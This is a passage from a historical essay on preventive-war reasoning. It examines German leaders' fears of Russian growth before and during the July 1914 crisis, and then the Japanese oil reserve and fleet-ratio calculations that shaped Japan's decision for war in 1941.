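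Suppose Russia completed its concentration on day 30. It needed five or six days to turn the railways over to military use, which left about 24 days for moving troops. If the new lines cut those 24 days by 30 per cent, Russia would be ready about a week earlier, on day 23. The small German force in the east would then face the assembled Russian army for 17 days, instead of 10, before help could start arriving from France. The Great Programme would also make that army larger.

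The General Staff could have left more divisions in the east, but only by taking them from the attack on France. A weaker attack would probably have taken longer, giving Russia still more time. Changes in France and Belgium could also slow the attack. The French reforms would take full effect by 1916, and a Belgian law of 1913 would strengthen the garrisons of Liège and Namur, two fortresses the Germans had to capture quickly.

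Attacking Russia first looked no better. Luntinen summarises an account of a 1912 German staff study that French intelligence obtained. According to the study, Germany could begin an eastern offensive on day 18 and reach a line from Vilna to Kiev by day 35. But the Germans expected the Russians to retreat into the interior, so Germany would still have no decisive result by day 45, and the French would be attacking from behind. This helps explain why Moltke gave up the eastern deployment plan in 1913.

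Germany and its allies had long been outnumbered. Even before France and Russia became allies, the French General Staff estimated that the two countries had 3.15 million men against the Triple Alliance's 2.81 million. German planners had accepted being outnumbered because they hoped to fight one enemy at a time. Schlieffen wrote his memorandum in December 1905, when Russia could barely fight, and the General Staff never worked out the second half of his plan, the campaign in the east. Once Russia could move quickly, Germany would have to fight both enemies at once.

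### How strong was Russia?

People who think Europe overrated Russia before 1914 often find Wohlforth's study useful, but his evidence for Germany is more mixed. *Germany's View of Russia on the Eve of War* (Roads to the Great War, 2021) reprints a passage in which he follows opinion in Berlin through several crises. In 1908–09 officials assumed that no rational Russian would risk a war. In 1912 the chancellor, the foreign minister, the war minister, the General Staff and the emperor, Wilhelm II, all thought Russia too weak to act. In October 1913 Wilhelm told the Austro-Hungarian foreign minister that he need not worry about Russia for another six years. Wilhelm had heard that the Tsar considered war impossible before then.

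Most German officials still had a low opinion of the Russian army in 1914. Moltke and other soldiers were pessimistic about the future because of Russia's finances and growing economy as well as the Great Programme. Moltke told his Austro-Hungarian counterpart in May that "it was impossible to compete with Russia as regards quantity". The date was also less settled than it looks in hindsight, since Wilhelm's six years would have lasted until 1919 and his generals were talking about 1917.

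Wohlforth also compares these opinions with political scientists' indices of national power. One index gives Russia 18 per cent of world power on the eve of the war. He thinks contemporary perceptions imply a figure nearer 10 per cent, with the difference going to Germany, though he admits that any such percentage is somewhat arbitrary. An index built largely from quantities is a poor guide to how well an army can fight, so the lower figure does not show that contemporaries underrated Russia.

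The Russian army was in several respects much weaker than its size suggested. French officers who served with it in 1912 reported that regimental officers lacked initiative, and that so many men worked in offices, kitchens and stores that barely a tenth of the troops appeared on the training ground. When a Bulgarian attaché predicted that Russia could concentrate its army in seventeen days, his British colleague replied that the Bulgarian had not allowed for the "stupidity and want of business capacity" of Russia's military and railway staffs, who never practised loading and unloading trains.

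Luntinen thinks Russia's main defect was that it could not sustain a long war, because it was industrially and socially backward. The French observers missed this because they were preparing for one great battle at the start. The war later strained the railways. Cvetkovski reports that they failed to move 6.8 per cent of the mining sector's freight in the second half of 1913 and 30.7 per cent two years later, although total traffic had grown.

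In August 1914 Russia launched the early attack on East Prussia that Zhilinsky had promised. It ended in disaster, which Luntinen blames on incompetent execution, but he thinks it still endangered the Germans and affected the Battle of the Marne, where the French and British stopped the German advance on Paris. The German General Staff therefore had good reason to fear a fast Russian attack, even by an army that fought badly, but less reason to assume that a larger Russian army would be as strong in battle as it was in numbers.

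Stevenson concludes that Germany's military advantage really had eroded significantly by 1914. He contrasts this with 1870, when the elder Moltke, uncle of the 1914 chief of staff, thought it better to fight France before it could enlarge and re-equip its army. The French reforms of the 1860s were too small to cancel Prussia's advantage. Generals used much the same argument in both years, but they had better evidence for it in 1914.

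In a more recent paper, *The Missing Link between System Structure and State Behavior*, Tessman, Peltier and Higgins try to explain how Berlin's view of Russia changed. They start from psychological research showing that people hold on to an estimate until a shock forces them to revise it. They argue that Japan's victory over Russia was such a shock and made German leaders dismissive of Russian power. After that, only large or sudden improvements would have changed their minds. They adjusted standard measures of national power to reflect these habits and compared the results with German diplomatic documents from 1871 to 1914.

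The adjusted scores matched the documents better than the raw scores, especially on the anxiety over Russia's recovery. Tessman and his co-authors take this as evidence that fear of a closing window drove German strategy. Their model gives a plausible reason why contempt could turn into alarm within a few years, but they tested it on only one country's leaders. It also cannot show whether the alarm was justified.

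### The only dependable ally

Germany also needed Austria-Hungary to keep a large part of the Russian army busy. In 1912 the Russians had 43 infantry divisions available against Germany and 39 against Austria-Hungary. If Austria-Hungary collapsed, or sent its army elsewhere, Russia could use many of those 39 divisions against a German frontier with few defenders. Italy was no replacement, since it was allied with Austria-Hungary but the two had been building fortifications and battleships against each other between 1904 and 1911.

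In the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, Serbia and Montenegro, both under Russian protection, took territory from the Ottoman Empire and became a greater threat to Austria-Hungary's southern border. In a war with Russia, Austria-Hungary would now probably have to fight on two fronts as well. Its General Staff had wanted a larger army for years, but the Austrian and Hungarian governments had blocked this, partly because of the cost.

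Moran writes that German leaders fully realised their ally, Austria-Hungary, was "scarcely able to function any longer as a Great Power". Russian generals had long believed something similar. In 1890 Nikolai Obruchev, chief of the Russian General Staff, told the French that he meant to attack Austria-Hungary first, whatever Germany did. He thought the empire would fall apart if Russia struck at once, because its Slav peoples would not fight against Russians.

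Germany's belief that conquest was easy made its ally's weakness more frightening. Van Evera argues that when states think attackers have the advantage, they feel less able to protect themselves and depend more on their allies.

Some evidence also suggested that the decline might slow or stop. The Balkan crisis ended Hungarian resistance to army increases, and Austria-Hungary passed another army law in 1914. In one report, which Wohlforth quotes, its General Staff even rated its chances in a war against Russia alone as "in no way unfavorable". Serbia had used up much of its money, weapons and ammunition and was searching desperately for rifles in the spring of 1914. That made 1914 a relatively good year for Austria-Hungary to fight Serbia, but Serbia was likely to rearm.

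### Could Germany have narrowed the gap?

In the two-state example, a declining state should wait if it expects to recover or to keep the shift small. Moltke expected neither. Vladimir Sukhomlinov, the Russian war minister, later said that even with French support Russia would have been inferior to Germany and Austria-Hungary until 1917, and perhaps until 1918. His date was close to Moltke's but, unlike Moltke's, it marked about when Russia and France would stop being the weaker side, not necessarily when they could conquer Germany.

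Moran argues that nobody in Europe was seeking war with Germany in 1914 and that Berlin knew it. Russian modernisation would have made the great offensive against France too risky, forcing Germany to adopt a more defensive strategy and a less assertive policy. German soldiers regarded that as an intolerable loss of freedom, but it would have been far less serious than being at Russia's mercy.

Germany also had unused resources. It had left many eligible men untrained. European military spending before 1914 was high by earlier standards, but Stevenson notes that it took a much smaller share of national income than in the late 1930s. The naval race with Britain was slowing, which could have freed money for the army. Germany had decided in 1912 to modernise its fortresses on the Russian border, and in 1914 it was considering more railways there. The main obstacles to doing more were the politics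 of taxation and the War Ministry's reluctance to dilute the army. These were serious, but the laws of 1912 and 1913 had shown that a government could overcome them when it was alarmed enough.

An earlier arms race suggests that another round of army increases need not have ended in war. Between 1887 and 1893 the continental powers passed a series of army bills amid diplomatic crises much like those before 1914. Stevenson finds that this led to a fairly stable balance with larger forces on both sides.

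The forecast for 1917 also assumed that Germany's rivals would carry out their plans in full. The French left had done well in the 1914 elections, and President Raymond Poincaré may have feared that parliament would weaken the three-year service law that autumn. Russia's new railways depended on continued French lending. When war broke out, Russia had formed only one new army corps and one rifle brigade under the Great Programme. The programme had barely started, so this does not prove that it would have failed, but a careful forecaster would have allowed for delays.

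Germany had less to gain from diplomacy. It had partly created its own two-front problem, because the Tsar turned to France only after Germany declined to renew its treaty with Russia in 1890. Restoring good relations would have been difficult by 1914, since Russia's main quarrel was with Austria-Hungary. Germany could have pressed its ally to accept a stronger Serbia in return for Russian restraint, but that bargain had the same commitment problem, since Russia could have abandoned its restraint once it was stronger. Germany might also have lost Austria-Hungary's trust in the meantime.

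## From forecast to war in July 1914

Generals in Berlin had made forecasts like Moltke's for forty years, and no chancellor had acted on them. In July 1914 Bethmann Hollweg encouraged Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia, although he knew Russia might intervene. Historians still disagree about whether he hoped to fight Russia before 1917 or hoped that Russia would stay out.

### The wars that civilians refused

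In 1875 France was enlarging its army, four years after losing a war to Germany. The elder Moltke expected another war and wanted to fight it before the French were ready. Bismarck let German newspapers print threats against France, but backed down when Britain and Russia protested. In 1887 Moltke and his deputy, Alfred von Waldersee, wanted to join Austria-Hungary in attacking Russia, which was building up its forces near the border. Bismarck refused, having signed a secret treaty with Russia that year. In 1905, after Japan had beaten Russia, Schlieffen seems to have favoured a war with France. Wilhelm and his chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, used diplomatic pressure over Morocco instead.

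Moran regards patience and timing as the greatest strengths of Bismarck, who remarked that winding a watch does not make time pass faster. Moran also finds that Germany usually held Austria-Hungary back in Balkan crises and warned Russia not to go too far. One exception came in 1909, when Bülow backed Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia by threatening Russia.

Germany's leaders refused a preventive war in 1905, when the country was stronger relative to its enemies than it would be in 1914. This suggests that a good chance of winning is not enough to cause such a war. Few people in Berlin feared Russia in 1905, so they had little reason to fight over its future strength. The absence of fear explains the refusal of 1887 less well, because the generals were already warning about Russia. Bismarck did not accept that war was inevitable just because soldiers expected it.

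### The meeting of 8 December 1912

On 2 December 1912, during the First Balkan War, Bethmann Hollweg told the Reichstag that Germany would fight if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary. Britain responded with a sharp warning. Wilhelm was furious, and on 8 December he met his senior generals and admirals without the chancellor. Moltke told them that war was unavoidable and had better come soon. The navy was not ready, so Wilhelm reluctantly agreed to wait. He also wanted the public to get used to the idea of war.

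The German historian Fritz Fischer made this meeting central to his case against Germany. In *War of Illusions*, published in German in 1969, he argued that the men present had decided on war and merely postponed it. *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017) is a debate over how well his evidence holds up. For the main article, Marc Trachtenberg went back to the documents. Fischer had cited a memorandum of 14 December to show that Bethmann Hollweg now wanted to prepare the nation psychologically for a great war. But the chancellor had called the services' proposals for strengthening Germany's defences "entirely unfeasible" at first glance, and had insisted that they keep any preparations secret and stay away from the newspapers.

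Hardly any historian now accepts Fischer's account of the meeting, and in 1988 Fischer denied having claimed that Germany had planned the war since 1912. German policy over the next year does not look like preparation for a war planned for a set date. Bethmann Hollweg was still restraining Austria-Hungary in 1913. Even Moltke advised his Austro-Hungarian counterpart, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, not to provoke a showdown with Serbia yet, because Germany would have trouble finding a slogan for a major war. The government enlarged the army but did little to prepare the economy. The meeting is good evidence that Moltke wanted an early war and that Wilhelm would listen to him, but it produced no plan for starting one.

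### Moltke's talk with Jagow

Moltke made his most explicit proposal for war on 20 May 1914, if Jagow's account is accurate. The two men were sharing a car back to Berlin after Wilhelm's reception at his palace in Potsdam (Nübel 2014, *Krise ohne Ende?*). According to notes Jagow made later, Moltke thought Germany was still more or less a match for its enemies and wanted a war before Russia finished arming. Jagow recalled declining, partly because the German economy was growing and time seemed to favour Germany.

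Other witnesses reported similar remarks. Conrad recorded that Moltke told him the same month that Germany was ready and "the sooner the better for us". The banker Max Warburg reported that on 21 June Wilhelm wondered whether it might be better to attack than to wait, because he thought Russia was building railways to prepare for a great war in 1916. Conrad also published his account after the war, so it is an imperfect check on Jagow's. But several people with different interests attributed the same argument to Moltke and his circle, and Moltke had certainly used it in 1912.

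The talk shows at most that the chief of staff recommended a preventive war and the foreign secretary turned him down. Over the next five weeks, Germany took no visible step towards provoking a war. The forecast was familiar in Berlin before anyone there had an occasion to act on it.

### The promise to Vienna

Wilhelm gave Austria-Hungary the blank cheque on 5 July, and Bethmann Hollweg confirmed it the next day. A member of the German leadership wrote in his diary that those who met on the 5th thought Russia would not join in if Austria-Hungary moved quickly. Trachtenberg points out that even John Röhl, a historian who believes Germany chose a European war that week, accepts this was the general view.

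Wilhelm's ambassador in Vienna had been urging restraint, and Wilhelm angrily wrote "Now or never!" on his report. Moran uses the phrase to sum up Germany's whole strategic position, but Trachtenberg notes that Wilhelm was referring only to a reckoning with Serbia. The rest of the comment supports Trachtenberg, because Wilhelm went on to write about disposing of the Serbs and did not mention Russia.

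The closing window helps to explain why the possibility of Russian intervention did not stop Wilhelm or Bethmann Hollweg, but not why they cared about Serbia. Austria-Hungary had its own grievances, and its ministers had their own version of the closing-window argument. The war minister, Alexander von Krobatin, told his colleagues on 7 July that they should fight immediately because the balance of power was bound to move against them. German leaders also worried about losing their only dependable ally. In November 1912 Bethmann Hollweg had said that Germany must stand by Austria-Hungary in a crisis, or it might later have to fight with only a weakened Austria beside it. He feared decline here too, but he was concerned about his ally's decline rather than Russia's railways.

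### The calculated risk

On 8 July Bethmann Hollweg discussed the possible results with his assistant, Kurt Riezler. He thought Germany had a chance of winning if war came in the east and Germany was fighting for Austria-Hungary rather than the other way round. If the Tsar did not want war, or a frightened France urged him to keep the peace, Germany could still hope to break up the Entente. Historians often call this policy a calculated risk.

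The origin of the quarrel mattered to this calculation. Bülow had explained in 1912 that the Moroccan crisis of 1911 would have been a bad occasion for war, because Germany would have had to attack France over a colonial dispute, Russia would have had to help France, and Austria-Hungary would not have had to help Germany. A war over Serbia would bring in the Austro-Hungarian army from the start. It would also be easier to present as defensive, and German leaders hoped that Britain might then stay neutral.

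A simple calculation shows how fear of decline could influence such a gamble. Suppose the German government values a successful local war against Serbia at 10, doing nothing at 7, and a continental war at 4. It should then take the risk only if it thinks Russia is more likely than not to stay out. If it expects to grow weaker, it might value doing nothing at only 5, and should then take the risk even if it thinks the chance of Russia staying out is only one in five. If it values doing nothing at less than 4, it should take the risk even if it is certain that Russia will fight.

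Bethmann Hollweg talked as though the status quo was losing its value. He doubted there was any point in planting trees on his estate near Berlin, because he expected the Russians to be there in a few years. On 20 July he spoke of Russia's "colossal explosive power" and predicted that Germany would be its first victim.

The forecast was also a reason to expect peace, because if Russia would not be ready until 1917, it had good reason to back down in 1914. Jagow made this argument on 18 July in his letter to Prince Lichnowsky, the ambassador in London. He wrote that Russia was not ready to strike now, but in a few years it would crush Germany with the number of its soldiers, while Germany's side grew steadily weaker. He concluded that it might still be possible to confine the war to Austria-Hungary and Serbia.

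Fischer paraphrased this letter as an argument for fighting Russia at the best available moment, and as describing an inevitable struggle between Teuton and Slav. Trachtenberg objects that Jagow mentioned no such struggle and that Fischer reversed Jagow's meaning. Trachtenberg is right that Jagow was explaining how to avoid a war with Russia. But Jagow also wrote that Germany should not shirk the conflict if it came, so he was arguing for more than a local war. Jagow thought Russia's weakness made Russian intervention less likely, and easier to bear if it happened.

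Until very late, some officials seem to have believed that the plan would work. Nübel cites the diary of Albert Hopman, a rear admiral in the Navy Office. On 24 July, the day after Austria-Hungary delivered its ultimatum, Hopman noted that the Foreign Office did not think serious complications were likely in the near future. Hopman was recording what the diplomats told him, and they may have been hiding what they expected. The same diplomats also knew that Russia might well fight. Bethmann Hollweg had said in February 1913 that Russia could hardly stand by while Austria-Hungary crushed Serbia.

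### The Riezler diary

Riezler's diary is the source for the conversation of 8 July and for a gloomier one the evening before, when Bethmann Hollweg said that the future belonged to Russia. The historian Karl Dietrich Erdmann edited the diary and published it in 1972. In 1983 the historian Bernd Sösemann pointed out that the July 1914 entries are on loose sheets, whereas Riezler wrote most of his wartime entries in notebooks. Sösemann suspected that Riezler had rewritten the July entries later. Erdmann defended them as genuine, and many historians still use them with caution.

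If Riezler did revise the entries, he probably did so when Germans were trying to answer the charge that their government had caused the war. That would have given him a motive to make Bethmann Hollweg sound more tragic and Russia more threatening, so the remarks about Russian growth are among those that need the most care. He would have had less reason to invent the plan to break up the Entente, since it makes Bethmann Hollweg look like a gambler.

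Much of the argument does not depend on the diary. On 6 July Lichnowsky told the British government that some people in Germany expected trouble and thought it would be better now than later. Jagow's letter contains both the forecast and the hope that Russia would hold back. In February 1918 Bethmann Hollweg told Conrad Haussmann, a member of the Reichstag, that the war had been preventive "in a certain sense". He said the military had claimed that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but would not be able to in two years. Haussmann made a note of the conversation, which took place after three and a half years of war but before Germany's defeat.

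The diary is the best evidence of how Bethmann Hollweg weighed the outcomes in the first days of the crisis. Without it, historians would have to rely on what his colleagues wrote and what he said years later. Even with the diary, Hew Strachan denies that Bethmann Hollweg thought in terms of preventive war or that Moltke's views on it played any part in July. Thomas Otte also thinks the chancellor was trying only to keep the war local. Trachtenberg cites both of them but considers the influence of preventive thinking irrefutable. The conversation with Haussmann makes it hard to believe that the forecast played no part, but it does not by itself establish that Bethmann Hollweg wanted a continental war.

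### From years to days

By the last week of July, German generals were worrying about Russia's immediate actions as well as the strength it would have in 1917. Moltke wrote an appraisal of the situation on 28 July and sent it to Bethmann Hollweg the next day. In the appraisal, titled *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis* in an English translation (Moltke, 1914), he reasoned from the alliances and did not mention 1917 or Russia's long-term expansion.

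Austria-Hungary had mobilised eight army corps against Serbia, and Russia was preparing to mobilise twelve. Austria-Hungary could not march into Serbia with a Russian army behind it, so it would have to mobilise the rest of its forces, making a clash with Russia inevitable. Germany would have to mobilise to save its ally, Russia would call up the rest of its army, and France would come to Russia's aid. Moltke accused the Russians of arranging matters so that they could blame Germany. He expected the war to ruin most of European civilisation for decades.

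He ended by asking the government to find out as soon as possible whether Russia and France were willing to risk war. Both were making preparations that would let them mobilise faster, and Germany's position was getting worse every day. This was a pre-emptive argument, since Moltke feared losing time in a war he thought was about to begin. He had not given up the preventive argument, though it was ill-suited to an official paper blaming Russia for the crisis. Van Evera quotes him as saying during the crisis that Germany would never again find conditions so good, because the French and Russian armies had not finished expanding.

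German intelligence received its first reports of Russian preparations early on 26 July and confirmed them the following afternoon. Fischer paid little attention to these measures, and Trachtenberg thinks this led him to make the German generals look more aggressive than they were. Trachtenberg believes they pressed for action mainly because they could see Russia gaining time. Fischer also quoted Bethmann Hollweg as admitting on 30 July that Russia did not want war and that its mobilisation was less serious than a western one. Trachtenberg found that the chancellor was summarising the Russian foreign minister's explanation and was talking about the partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary; the Germans did not yet know about the general mobilisation.

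After learning on 29 July that Britain would probably fight if France was attacked, Bethmann Hollweg changed direction and urged Vienna to stop at Belgrade and negotiate. Van Evera interprets this as an attempt to escape a gamble that had gone wrong. It came too late to change policy in Vienna. On 30 July the chancellor told Prussian ministers that "control had been lost, and the stone had started rolling". Russia ordered general mobilisation that evening, and Berlin had reliable confirmation at 11.45 the next morning. Germany began preliminary mobilisation at one o'clock.

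The German war plan left little time for talks after that. Bethmann Hollweg had said a week earlier that if Russia mobilised, Germany would have to strike at once to have any chance of winning. Van Evera even suggests that German leaders decided to attack when they heard of the partial mobilisation. The forecast for 1917 explains little about these last hours. The war plan depended on Russia mobilising slowly, so the government would have been under much the same pressure even if it had not expected Russia to grow stronger.

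But Moltke does not seem to have regretted that the plan left no way out. On 1 August a mistaken report from London suggested that Britain and France might stay neutral. Wilhelm wanted to send the whole army east, but Moltke told him that it was impossible to improvise the deployment of millions of men. Moltke was also dismayed that the war might now not happen at all, and feared that Russia would back out next.

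### What German leaders wanted

Historians disagree most sharply about how German leaders ranked the possible outcomes. Dale Copeland, a political scientist whose argument Jervis summarises, believes that they preferred a continental war even to a successful local war against Serbia, because it might be their last chance to fight before Russia became too strong. On this view, the government delayed in late July mainly so that Russia would take the blame, and the order in which the armies mobilised is a distraction. In the numerical example, this would mean valuing continental war at more than 10.

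Copeland's account fits what Moltke said in 1912 and did on 1 August, but it fits the civilian leaders less well. In early July they repeatedly told each other that Russia might stay out, and Jagow tried to explain why it would. They presented these predictions as good news, but the predictions would have been disappointing if they had wanted Russia to fight.

Levy concludes that German leaders preferred a local war but accepted the risk of a general one. This matches Jagow's letter and the conversation of 8 July. It also explains Bethmann Hollweg's alarm on 29 July, since he had accepted the risk of war with France and Russia but not with Britain as well. Van Evera goes somewhat further and thinks that German leaders probably preferred a continental war to the status quo, provided that Austria-Hungary joined in and Britain did not. If so, they had little to lose by forcing the crisis, even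 though many would have been happy with a diplomatic victory.

Fischer saw the war as a bid for world power, not mainly as a result of fear, and argued that the ruling classes also hoped it would ease tensions at home. Trachtenberg finds no direct evidence that Germany's ambitions led to the decisions of July, although those ambitions were large and the government was soon discussing annexations. He compares the problem to investigating the death of a heavy smoker with a bad heart who was killed in a plane crash. There is even less support for the argument about domestic tensions. Bethmann Hollweg said in June 1914 that a world war would greatly strengthen the Social Democrats and might topple some thrones. The French historian Raymond Poidevin searched the German archives and found no document in which business leaders called for war.

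Some of Fischer's work has survived these criticisms. Stephen Schuker, who replied to Trachtenberg in the same collection, thinks that Trachtenberg greatly exaggerated the faults in Fischer's use of evidence, and that Fischer's readings were usually convincing. He also questions whether the war was preventive at all. German leaders had no intelligence showing that Russia would turn hostile once it had rebuilt its army, so in his view they were reacting to a vague and hypothetical threat. Robert Jervis, who introduced the debate, finds their fears more reasonable. A government can rarely obtain intelligence about what a rival will want in three years, which is why the commitment problem is so hard to solve. But Schuker's objection suggests that German leaders treated the worst possible use of Russian power as the most likely one.

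Trachtenberg accepts that preventive thinking influenced German policy, but he does not think this makes Germany mainly responsible, because he finds similar thinking elsewhere. In early 1913 General Édouard de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, favoured a war soon because France and Russia were ready and Austria-Hungary was in confusion. On 6 August 1914, after the war had begun, Poincaré feared that Germany might accept an American offer to mediate, because he thought a peace without victory would leave Germany as strong as before and France exposed to new threats.

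According to Jervis, Copeland answers that France and Russia would have preferred the status quo or a negotiated settlement, and prepared to fight only because they believed a German attack was days away. Schuker adds that preventive thinking in those countries was largely confined to soldiers, who had less influence there than in Germany. These are strong objections. Poincaré made his remark after Germany had invaded Belgium and declared war on France, so it is weak evidence that he would have started a war to prevent German growth. It does show how quickly a leader already at war can come to see peace as more dangerous than fighting.

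Christopher Clark also spreads the responsibility. In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) he stresses Serbia's part in the quarrel and argues that Russia's early military preparations greatly increased the danger of a general war. His account helps to explain how the crisis grew, but the promise of 5 July still needs explaining, because Bethmann Hollweg and Wilhelm gave it before Russia had taken any of those measures.

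Levy's account seems the most convincing for Bethmann Hollweg and Jagow, while Copeland's comes closer to explaining Moltke. Bethmann Hollweg could take the gamble without sharing Moltke's wish for a war, as long as he believed Moltke's forecast enough to think that failure would be bearable.

### Why they thought they could win

A closing window gives leaders a reason to fight only if they think they can still win. Van Evera attributes much of their confidence to the cult of the offensive, the belief that attackers had the advantage. The French general Ferdinand Foch, who later commanded the Allied armies, used arithmetic to argue that faster-firing weapons helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and every man fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders, and at ten shots a minute they fire 10,000 more.

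The sum is correct but misleading. The attackers have twice as many rifles in both cases, so their relative advantage has not changed. Foch also left out that the defenders can shoot from trenches while the attackers cross open ground, so ten times as many bullets harm the attackers much more than the defenders. British and French officers hoped that high morale would make up for this.

Van Evera finds a similar optimism about politics. Many Germans expected small or cautious states to give way to a strong one instead of joining its enemies. As late as 3 August, Moltke thought Belgium might come to terms once it understood how serious its position was. Jagow had predicted in February that the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France.

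Some officers held subtler versions of these beliefs. The German writer Friedrich von Bernhardi admitted that defence was stronger on the battlefield, but thought that attack was better in a war as a whole. Schlieffen planned to go round the French fortresses because he knew a frontal assault would bring heavy losses. He also feared that a long war would wreck modern economies, so he looked for a way to keep the war short. His plan, however, required the attack in the west to go almost perfectly.

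Germans spoke of a quick victory in public and often in private. The Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported during the crisis that the General Staff expected to defeat France within four weeks. Wilhelm told departing troops that they would be home before the leaves fell. Fischer took such confidence as evidence that Germany had chosen a war it expected to win easily.

The historian Stig Förster has found a much gloomier view inside the army. Nübel quotes a letter from 1905 in which Moltke predicted a people's war that no single battle could decide. He expected France to fight until its whole strength was broken, and Germany to be utterly exhausted even if it won. Some General Staff studies concluded that Germany could not surround and destroy the French army as Schlieffen had hoped. When Conrad asked Moltke in May 1914 what he would do if the attack in the west failed, Moltke shrugged and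 said he would do what he could.

This evidence shows at most that some officers expected a long war. Trachtenberg notes that Lothar Burchardt, whose research Förster built on, claimed only that some important officers, Moltke above all, were thinking of a war that might last about two years. Even they did little to prepare for it. Political leaders could not agree on expensive economic preparations, and Nübel adds that claims that a modern war must be short made such preparations seem less urgent. Generals also had professional reasons to sound confident. They had asked for and received larger armies, and a chief of staff who announced that the army could not win would have been admitting failure.

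Förster finds it hard to see how anyone could reasonably expect such a war, fail to prepare for it and still recommend it. In the earlier two-state example, once the cost of war is high enough, raising it further makes waiting more attractive. A low chance of winning also makes waiting more attractive. Moltke's private pessimism should therefore have made him more cautious.

He avoided this conclusion by assuming that war was inevitable. On that assumption, he did not need to show that war was better than peace or that Germany would probably win, only that 1914 was a better year to fight than 1917. The figures for the Russian army seemed to support that. On the night of 30 July he told his adjutant that Britain would join in and that nobody knew how the war would end. He was in tears, according to the adjutant's private papers.

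## Japan's two clocks: oil and warships

German generals judged Russia by its army corps and railway lines, and had to guess how well a larger Russian army would fight. Japanese planners in 1941 had more direct measures of their own decline. They counted how many months their oil would last without imports, and they compared the size of their fleet with the American fleet. The oil reserve began to shrink in the summer of 1941, and the navy expected its fleet to fall further behind the American fleet every year from 1942.

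### How long the oil would last

Japan produced little oil and bought most of what it used from the United States. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) estimates that the American embargo cut off 80 per cent of the oil Japan needed. Japanese leaders had foreseen this danger and built up a reserve in the late 1930s. But the war in China kept using oil, and talks with the Dutch East Indies, the obvious alternative supplier, failed in June 1941.

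The Cabinet Planning Board's *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941), dated 29 July, lists how soon Japan would need fresh supplies of each fuel if it fought. Crude oil would last four to six months, ordinary gasoline two and a half months, and heavy oil about six weeks. These periods are so short partly because the board left out stocks the armed forces already held.

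Estimates that included the military's own fuel were longer. Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the Naval General Staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. The US Army historian Louis Morton reports this in an essay also called *Japan's Decision for War*, and adds that army leaders thought the supply sufficient. Russett (1972), in *No Clear and Present Danger*, says military leaders expected the reserves to last two years at most.

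Teiichi Suzuki, the president of the Planning Board, gave a much earlier date. He told the conference of 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, however strictly the government rationed civilians (Suzuki, 1941, *Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). He may have left out the navy's stocks, as his board had done in July, which would explain most of the difference between his estimate and Nagano's.

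Suppose imports stopped in August 1941, and Japan's oil reserve would have lasted 24 months at peace or 18 months at war. Japan would then use oil a third faster at war than at peace, and each month of waiting would use up enough oil for about three weeks of fighting.

| War begins | Reserve left, in months of use without a war | Months of fighting it would support |
|---|---|---|
| August 1941 | 24 | 18 |
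| December 1941 | 20 | 15 |
| March 1942 | 17 | About 13 |
| December 1942 | 8 | 6 |

The reserve only had to last until Japan could replace it. Suzuki thought Japanese forces could secure the key points in the south in three or four months. He expected Japan to get some oil and other materials after about six months, and to make full use of them after two years. On the figures in the table, Japan could have waited until December 1942 and still had enough fuel to last until the first oil arrived from the south. But if the reserve was going to run out in June or July 1942, as Suzuki said, Japan had to attack by about the end of 1941.

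Even 18 months of fuel would not last the two years Japan needed to bring the southern oil fields into full use. The fleet would have to cover the gap with whatever oil ships could bring home before then. The Planning Board warned that unless Japan quickly won control of the southern seas, it would lose ships faster than it could build them.

### From freeze to embargo

The United States had been tightening its controls for a year. In 1940 Congress required export licences for fuel oil and scrap iron, but the government still allowed most of the trade. On 26 July 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt froze Japanese assets, against the advice of Admiral Harold Stark, his chief of naval operations. A Japanese buyer now needed permission to spend dollars as well as to export the oil. The British and the Dutch imposed similar controls, so Japan could not simply buy elsewhere.

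Tokyo had not expected this. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War* reports that the government and the high command had put the chance of an economic break at 50 percent or less. The monograph's dates for the embargo are confused. It records an American ban on aviation gasoline on 1 August and a general embargo on 17 August, but its chronology also has the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopping gasoline shipments on 8 October. The confusion is understandable, because officials stopped the oil by withholding permissions, and no single public order announced a complete ban.

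Historians disagree about whether Roosevelt intended to stop all the oil. In the 1970s Irvine Anderson and Jonathan Utley argued that he meant to keep licensing some, so he could increase or relax the pressure. In their account, a committee led by Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, refused to release Japanese funds, and Roosevelt did not realise until about September that the flow had stopped. By then, restoring it would have looked like a retreat. Acheson does not seem to have thought the policy very dangerous. Record quotes him as saying before Pearl Harbor that "no rational Japanese" could expect anything but disaster from attacking the United States.

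Waldo Heinrichs, in *Threshold of War* (1988), sees the embargo as more deliberate. He thinks Roosevelt wanted to keep Japan from attacking the Soviet Union while the Soviets were struggling to survive the German invasion. Russett also treats the embargo as deliberate, describing it as the culmination of dozens of economic measures meant to make Japan give up its war in China. He says that people in Washington widely recognised the risk of war. Marshall, in *To Have and Have Not* (1995), summarises another view, from the Israeli scholar Abraham Ben-Zvi, that an indecisive Roosevelt left policy towards Japan to hard-line officials.

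Anderson and Utley have the better explanation of the first few weeks. On 24 July Roosevelt was still hinting to the Japanese ambassador, Kichisaburo Nomura, that he might stop gasoline shipments, which suggests that he saw an embargo as a threat he could hold in reserve. But he could have let some oil through in the autumn and chose not to, so he had adopted the embargo by then, whoever started it. Officials in Tokyo could not know that he might originally have wanted something milder, and they had to plan for receiving no oil.

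### Why the navy wanted 70 per cent

The Japanese navy had planned for decades to fight a larger American fleet near Japan. Hirama (1991), in *Japanese Naval Preparations for World War II*, argues that limits on the navy's armament shaped its strategic outlook from the beginning. Its planners expected the Americans to cross the Pacific, and assumed that a fleet lost about a tenth of its fighting power for every thousand miles it sailed from its base. After three thousand miles, an American fleet with a strength of 100 would fight at a strength of 70, and a Japanese fleet of 70 could meet it on equal terms.

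The rule was rough, but it explains why Japanese officers attached so much importance to what looks like a small difference. If the American fleet started at 100 and lost a tenth of its remaining strength with each thousand miles, it would have about 73 left after three thousand miles. A Japanese fleet of 60 would then be about 18 percent weaker than the American one.

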